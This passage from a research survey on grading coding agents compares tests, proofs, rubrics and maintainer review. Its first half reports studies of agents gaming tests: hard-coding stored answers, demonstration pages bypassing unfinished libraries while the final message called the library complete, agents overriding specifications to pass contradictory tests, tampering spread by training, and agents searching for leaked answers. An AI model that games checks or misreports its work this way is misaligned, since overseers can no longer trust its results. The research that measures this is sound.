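Zhao and colleagues classified few failures as deliberate exploits, yet they call the whole gap "reward hacking". In most failures, features did not work together or missed edge cases. Some of the gap must reflect difficulty, because combining features is harder than building them separately, and an honest but weaker programmer would have a gap too. The benchmark has no comparison group of agents that work without the visible tests, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from fitting to those tests and how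 much from difficulty.

Giving agents some tests of combined features produced mixed results. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. The gap for a C compiler grew by 25 points.

In another run on the compiler task, a search procedure wrote many candidate programs and favoured those that passed the most visible tests. One candidate was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead chose a program that passed 97% of the visible tests only by reproducing stored answers to them, although it passed none of the hidden tests.

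A compiler built by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision shows how a solver can omit behaviour that its tests don't check. Its developers had tested it on a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, and it compiled them all. It passed 97.8% of the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures were on the 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The compiler should have rejected these programs but accepted most of them. The standard collection checks only whether valid programs run correctly, so the compiler could pass it without rejecting invalid ones.

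### A component library with and without test access

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compares agents with and without access to test results. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of parts for web pages, in a different programming framework. They could run the original and read its code, so the intended behaviour was clear. The prompt also explicitly required a library of reusable parts rather than a single demonstration page.

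The researchers prepared 222 tests of the table's behaviour. A web component does nothing until a page displays it, so the tests run on a demonstration page that is supposed to use the library. Two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each attempted the task nine times. In three attempts, each agent had no access to the tests. In the other six, it could run the tests and see each test's name and result but not its code. Three of these six attempts included a warning to treat the tests as an aid, not the goal.

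| | Without test access | With test access |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 12 |
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in 11 runs, 161 in one |
| Runs in which the page bypassed part of the library | 0 | 7 |

Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries. Agents with access passed nearly all of them, but in seven runs the demonstration page had its own code for at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, and the library's version of that function was unused or missing. One run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines. The run that passed 161 tests had access to them but never ran them, and its library was sound.

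To confirm that the code was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled it in the library and reran the tests. The results stayed the same in all 12 cases. When they disabled the code in a library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 tests for resizing columns failed.

The zero in the table's last row is partly a result of the experiment's design. Agents without test access wrote no demonstration page, so they had no page in which to bypass the library, although they could still have left functions out of it. The researchers later wrote pages that called these agents' libraries. The Claude agent passed all 222 tests with a library that the page really used in four of its six runs with test access, so access was not simply harmful.

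It is unclear whether the seven runs count as gaming. The tests were fair, and a complete library would have passed them all. Ma and colleagues therefore distinguish the agents' behavior from reward hacking and leave open whether the agents lacked integrity or competence. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew what it was leaving out. But the same agent described the library as complete in its final message, so it may not have noticed the omissions.

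### Tests that contradict the specification

Gaming is easier to recognise when no correct program can pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks so that no correct program could pass. One problem asks how many numbers in a range are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct answer is two (12 and 18), but the altered test expects three.

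The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicted it. A pass therefore means that the agent disregarded the specification. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered answer and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered in the same way.

Some of the 76% may be honest misunderstandings, because ordinary SWE-bench tests sometimes require unstated details, and an agent might mistake an altered answer for one of them. A second version of the tasks makes this less likely by keeping the original test and adding one that contradicts it. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in this version.

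GPT-5 must also have detected many of the contradictions. When it could end a task by flagging it for a human, its pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option reduced its performance on the normal tasks only slightly, so it was not flagging everything. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate on the contradictory tasks changed much less.

Pass rates also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% when it was instructed to follow the specification and pass all tests, and 1% when it was instructed to stop and report flawed tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.

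More recent models still differ widely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against cheating to pass it. GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7% of cases when it worked alone. It broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions included a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The same tests can therefore falsely accept code at very different rates depending on the model, one sentence of instructions and what other agents have done.

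Training can also spread gaming from a few examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles that a model can either solve or pass by tampering with the files. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The team then added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which models trained on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. A standard filter had kept only solutions that passed, but 1.2% of them cheated. After reinforcement learning, one model that had not learned to tamper before did so in 96% of its answers, though some models still did not. Zhang saw no such growth, probably because each wrong program in that study was specific to one problem, whereas tampering works on every puzzle, so training can reward it every time.

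A score doesn't reveal failed attempts to game the tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models new problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments where answers did leak. This is plausible, but a record of the attempts cannot show how the models learned the behavior.

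### What hidden tests fix

Hiding a benchmark's tests prevents solvers from fitting their programs to particular test cases. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also did worse on the normal ones. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance on normal tasks and stopped tampering, but agents continued to game the tests in other ways.

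The tests and answers must also be inaccessible to the solver. Liu and colleagues found that an agent had obtained the original fix or the hidden tests in 19 of 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks. It resolved 65% of the tasks, compared with 50% when they blocked the routes it had used to get this material. The difference is 9 tasks, so the agent could probably have solved about half of the 19 without it.

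But hidden tests cannot reveal failures in behaviour that no test checks. The libraries that agents built without test access lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents had not noticed, and in their own checks they never tried the parts in a browser as a user would. If the 222 tests had also omitted those behaviours, the incomplete libraries would have scored 100%.

Hiding tests from a solver also doesn't stop training from selecting for behavior that passes them. A model that never reads the tests is still rewarded for passing them, and over thousands of tasks it can learn which kinds of work don't affect the reward. Developers select by test score too when they choose which checkpoint to keep, as Liu and colleagues did with SWE-bench Verified. Their smaller model peaked at 64.2% and lost 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, so the choice made a substantial difference to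 the score. They reserved SWE-bench Pro for the final test, where the gains persisted.

### When an omission is reasonable

An omission is evidence that a solver adapted to the tests only if the prompt states the missing behaviour or a competent reader could infer it. Otherwise, the solver may have interpreted the prompt differently from the prompt's author.

The objection is weak against *Building to the Test*, because the prompt explicitly required a reusable library. It does apply to another of the study's findings. The Claude agent wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run when it had no access to the study's tests, and none when it did. Ma and colleagues count this as a loss of craftsmanship, but the prompt did not ask for test files, and an agent with 222 ready-made tests could reasonably decide it needed no more.

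Comparing runs with and without access can help settle such cases. If a solver delivers something without access but omits it with access, its reading of the prompt probably doesn't explain the omission, since the task description is the same. If the solver omits it both times, the cause may be the prompt or the solver's training, which affects both runs. TestJack's rule for deciding when to blame the prompt can't separate these two explanations either. Separating them would require training the same model on stronger tests, as Liu and colleagues did, and checking whether the omission disappears.

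## Proofs, rubrics and human review as alternatives to tests

Even hidden tests miss some behaviour, so a benchmark can instead require a mathematical proof of correctness, have a language model grade the code against a checklist, or ask the project's maintainers to review it. Each method avoids some of the errors of testing but introduces others.

### Proving a program correct

*Formal verification* replaces the test suite with a specification written in logic. The *precondition* describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the *postcondition* describes what must be true of its output. For the second-largest problem, with a list `xs` and a result r, they could be:

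- precondition: `xs` contains at least two distinct values
- postcondition: r is in `xs`, at least one value in `xs` is larger than r, and all the values larger than r are equal

A program called a *verifier* checks a proof that the code satisfies the postcondition on every input that satisfies the precondition. Someone usually has to supply parts of the proof, such as *loop invariants*, which are statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. The loop that starts at 0 has no valid proof because it returns 0 on [-1, -2, -3], which does not contain 0, so verification fails even if nobody thinks to try negative numbers.

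A proof removes false acceptances caused by missing inputs, but the result depends on the specification. If the specification omits the condition that all the values larger than r are equal, the smallest value in the list satisfies the postcondition, and the verifier will accept a proof that `min(xs)` is correct.

### VeriContest and its specifications

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, built a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Each problem comes with a description, a specification, a solution that the contest site accepted, a proof that the solution meets the specification, and tests. They define two properties of a good specification:

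- It is *sound* if every program that correctly solves the problem satisfies it.
- It is *complete* if every program that satisfies it correctly solves the problem.

If A(S) is the set of programs that satisfy the specification S, soundness means C ⊆ A(S) and completeness means A(S) ⊆ C. An unsound specification causes false rejections, and an incomplete one causes false acceptances. (Staats and colleagues use the same two words for oracles, but with the meanings swapped.)

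A proof that the accepted solution meets the specification shows only that one correct program satisfies it, though Xie and colleagues treat it as establishing that the specification is sound. If a problem has several right answers, the specification could require the one this solution returns, and the proof would still succeed. A reference solution that passes its own test suite is equally weak evidence that the suite is sound. Catching overly narrow specifications depends on the experts who also read each one for requirements that fit only one implementation.

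The team still used tests to check completeness. A *negative test* pairs a valid input with a wrong output, which the team produced by planting bugs in the solution or altering its output directly. A tool called Post2Exe turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that accepts or rejects outputs, and any postcondition that accepts a wrong output is incomplete. For example, one problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [-1, -1] if the number is absent. Its specification accepted [-9, -8] because it did not rule out other negative positions.

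Post2Exe could convert 854 of the postconditions and found 60 of them incomplete, although experts had already reviewed the specifications by hand. A manual check of the other 152 found 13 more. Across all stages, the team corrected 132 specifications, or 13% of the benchmark. There was a median of 2,610 negative tests per problem, but a finite set of wrong outputs cannot prove that a specification is complete, just as a finite test suite cannot prove that a program is correct.

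Verification also adds a new kind of false rejection, because a correct program is rejected if nobody finds a proof. Given a correct program and its specification, GPT-5.5 produced a valid proof in one attempt for only 13.8% of the problems. On a sample of 200 problems, ten rounds of repair with the verifier's error messages raised its success rate to 48.5%. Newer models probably do better, but a benchmark that required a proof from GPT-5.5 would have rejected most correct programs. Given only the description, the model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a fully verified program for 6.8%.

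Many problems don't suit the method. The team excluded 2,294 of the 3,654 problems it screened, mostly because they needed language features or data structures that Verus does not support or that are hard to verify. It dropped another 354 because it could not finish a proof in the time allowed. These were all short contest programs, so verifying a change to Django or SymPy would be much harder.

### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

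Writing specifications by hand takes expert time, which could be saved by having a model write them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 human-written C programs, 500 correct and 903 wrong. They gave three models a problem description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and had each model write a specification for a verifier to check.

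With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 126 of the correct programs (25%) and 33 of the wrong ones (4%). In 27 of those 33 cases, the specification described the program's wrong behaviour as if it were the requirement. In the other six, it was too loose to expose the bug. If half of a benchmark's submissions were correct, then at these rates about 87% of the accepted programs would be correct, but the verifier would reject three quarters of the correct programs. The models ran without their reasoning mode and the verifier had a 30-second limit, so with reasoning and more time it might reject fewer correct programs.

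A rejection was also poor evidence that a program was wrong. For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that could be confirmed both to match the problem and to expose the mistake. Many of the others failed because their specifications contained a syntax error or a false requirement.

One correct program in the study shows why models tend to write specifications that follow the code rather than the problem. The program counts the cells in a rhombus of size n with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification that required the result to equal this formula, and the verifier immediately proved that the program met it. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, which builds the rhombus layer by layer, it wrote a layer-by-layer specification. This specification follows the problem more closely, but the verifier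 could not prove that it agrees with the formula. The first specification is easy to prove because it repeats the program, and it would have been just as easy to prove if the formula had been wrong. Expected answers recorded from a reference solution have the same weakness, because they repeat any mistakes in that solution.

Informal reasoning did better as a grader in this study. HoarePrompt has a model work through a program and describe the program's state in ordinary language. Using GPT-5.5 on 557 of the programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones. It doesn't guarantee that an accepted program is correct, but a proof against an unreliable specification doesn't either.

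Preconditions can also be wrong. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a specification for the task "given a whole number x, return any larger one". Its postcondition is correct, and it accepts all six valid sample outputs and rejects all six invalid ones. But its precondition is always false, so it excludes every input and any program satisfies the specification. They wrote the example by hand to show that testing only the postcondition can miss this fault, so it does not show how often models make the mistake.

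They also describe a faulty reference specification in CLEVER, an existing benchmark for the proof language Lean. The task is to compute the area of a triangle from its base and height. Because of a misplaced bracket, the whole requirement applies only when the base is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the specification therefore allows any answer, including 999. A benchmark that compares generated specifications with this reference would mark a correct specification as different.

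### Specifications that run as programs

A specification can still be useful without a proof. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has models write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions, which work much like the checkers for contest problems. A specification passes if it accepts every valid example and rejects every invalid one. The table gives the best model for each kind of task.

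| Tasks | Best model | Accepts all valid examples | Rejects all invalid examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,494 single functions | GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |

Specifications for single functions tended to be too loose, while those for repository tasks more often rejected valid behaviour. These are 2025 models, but their results here contrast sharply with their coding ability, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolves 77.2% of the same SWE-bench Verified tasks.

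The repository scores need some caution, because the valid examples come from running SWE-bench's tests on the reference fix. For example, a specification for django-16667 that required the submitted values to be returned, as Django's existing convention suggests, would reject the reference fix and count as wrong. The invalid examples all come from the unrepaired code, so a specification that catches the original bug can get a full score even if it would accept a bad fix.

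### Rubrics applied without running code

A *rubric* is a checklist of what a good solution should do. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade patches without running any code, so grading requires neither tests nor a working copy of the software.

1. An agent reads the issue and explores the repository as it was before the fix. It does not see the reference patch or any submission. It learns only how many lines the reference patch changed, which determines roughly how many criteria to write.
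2. The agent writes yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Its instructions are to include only criteria that any correct solution can meet.
3. A second model reads the issue, the submitted patch and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. It sees neither the weights nor the repository.
4. The score is the weighted share of the criteria that the patch meets.

For example, if the criteria have weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1 and a patch misses only the one with weight 2, it scores 7/9, or 78%. A patch can therefore earn partial credit, and it can use any function name if the issue doesn't specify one. There is no pass mark, so the scores don't yield a resolve rate.

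To check the method, Gerek and colleagues compared its scores with test results for 7,291 patches on SWE-bench Verified. For each of 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, they calculated how often a randomly chosen passing patch would score higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. The average was 83%. On 109 tasks, every passing patch scored higher than every failing one, while on 35 the scores did no better than chance. These figures measure agreement with the tests rather than accuracy, because a perfect grader would disagree with the tests wherever they are wrong.

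They went through individual cases where the rubric and the tests disagreed, and found mistakes on both sides. They do not offer a rule for deciding which to believe.

In django-16667, nine patches that follow the existing convention and change only the relevant file scored 100% on the rubric, although all of them fail the test for "0-0-0". The test is overspecified, and the rubric corrects for this. In django-14122, the task is to stop a table's default sort order from affecting how the database groups rows. One patch also stopped sort orders that the user explicitly requests from affecting the grouping. It passed the tests but scored only 8% on the rubric, compared with 96% for the reference. The patch lost points for this real fault under one criterion, but most of the gap came from other criteria, some of which required the reference's method or were marked unmet by mistake.

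In astropy-8707, a patch scored 94% on the rubric even though it contained a malformed line that stopped Python from loading the code. A simple syntax check would have caught this. In django-10914, four patches made the same effective change to one setting and nothing else. Three scored 76% and the fourth 24%, so the model that applied the rubric must have made at least one mistake.

Some criteria may also be overspecified. The reference patches scored 81% on average, and 47 of the 500 scored below 50%. Rubrics separated passing patches from failing ones better when the passing patches resembled the reference (87%) than when they did not (76%). This gap could arise because some criteria required the reference's approach, because the models remembered the original fixes, or because the unusual patches had faults that the tests missed.

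### Asking maintainers

The most direct way to find out whether a project would accept a patch is to ask its maintainers. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares maintainers' decisions with test results. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

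The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

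The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches from models as often as they wrongly reject good patches from people. The 68% is also imprecise. With 47 patches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margin of error for the gap does not include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, and those are false acceptances by the tests. They rejected others for code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions. *Mergeability* covers style and ease of maintenance as well as functional correctness, so the result does not mean that half of the passing patches are functionally incorrect. A maintainer could reasonably refuse a 40-line version of `second_largest` that returns the right answer for every list. METR does not present the gap as a limit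 on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's evidence that the benchmark often rejects correct patches. But the sample is small and leaves out Django and SymPy, which supply many of the disputed cases, and a working patch can still be unfit to merge.

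In an earlier comparison, from 2025, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were much harder than the ones in the 2026 study, and their human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17. METR therefore warns against comparing the two studies directly.

### FrontierCode

Having maintainers read every submission is too slow for a benchmark meant to test many models. For its FrontierCode benchmark, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has maintainers set the standard in advance. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote the first version's tasks from their own repositories and defined what counts as mergeable there. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the next version grades submissions with hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric for correct behaviour, regressions, style and project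 conventions.

This design lets each method catch faults the other can miss. The tests run the code, so a patch that Python cannot load would fail, and the rubric can penalise faults that no test checks. But the tests can still be overspecified, and the rubric still needs a grader to interpret it. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. If 29% of passing submissions on SWE-Bench Pro were wrong, as TestJack's audit suggests, an 81% reduction would leave about 5.5%, though Cognition may define a false positive differently.

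FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, again grades whether a maintainer would merge a change. Its scores cannot be compared directly with SWE-Bench Pro scores because the tasks and the standard for success both differ.

### Cost and consistency

| Method | Cost | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Proof (Xie and colleagues) | About 7 minutes of expert review per problem, on top of up to 40 minutes to write the code and proof | Two experts agreed on 86% of the postconditions that Post2Exe could not convert |
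| Rubric (Gerek and colleagues) | About 25 cents per task and half a cent per patch | Scores vary by about 2 points when a model applies the same rubric again, and by about 8 points between rubrics (standard deviations) |
| Maintainer review (METR) | A maintainer's paid time for every patch | Maintainers accepted 68% of patches that their projects had already merged |

Rubrics are by far the cheapest way to grade many submissions. Fifteen systems that each attempt 500 tasks produce 7,500 patches. At the prices in the table, writing the rubrics and grading all the patches would cost about $160. If a maintainer took ten minutes per patch, reviewing them all would take 1,250 hours. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, but that time does not grow with the number of models. Proofs can be checked automatically, but every new submission needs a new proof.

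The consistency figures measure different things. The figure for specifications measures agreement between the two expert reviewers. They disagreed on 21 of the 152 postconditions, and these included 10 of the 13 incomplete ones, so their disagreements helped identify incomplete specifications. METR assigned each patch to a single maintainer, so its 68% reflects both differences between maintainers and changes in a project's standards since the original merge.

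Most of the variation in rubric-based scores comes from differences in how the rubric is written. The scores of two patches are comparable only if both were graded with the same rubric, and even a repeatable score can be wrong. Giving the grading model more time to reason made its scores less consistent, and the study could not show whether it made them more accurate.

### Making the choice of oracle explicit

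Ebrahim (2026), in *Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair*, argues that a benchmark should declare its oracle as a design decision, so that other researchers can inspect or replace it. Most benchmarks leave this decision implicit in their test files. Passing a test suite is quick to check but open to overfitting. Comparing a submission's behaviour with the reference solution's allows for different code, but can enforce incidental behaviour of the reference. Checking logical properties can give stronger guarantees, but only where someone has written a suitable specification.

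Ebrahim also separates two decisions that benchmarks tend to merge, with one oracle for whether a task is fit to include and another for whether a submission is correct. The reference solution helps with the first decision by showing that the task can be solved, but it doesn't have to be the only correct answer for the second. In django-16667, the reference shows that the crash can be fixed, but a grader could still accept patches that return the submitted values.

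Declaring an oracle could let researchers grade the same submissions with different oracles and measure how much the results change. METR has already done this on SWE-bench Verified by comparing test results with maintainers' judgments. A declared oracle can still be inaccurate. BenchCraft, Ebrahim's system for generating small Python repair tasks, still relies on tests, and Ebrahim acknowledges that its checks do not establish correctness beyond what they cover.
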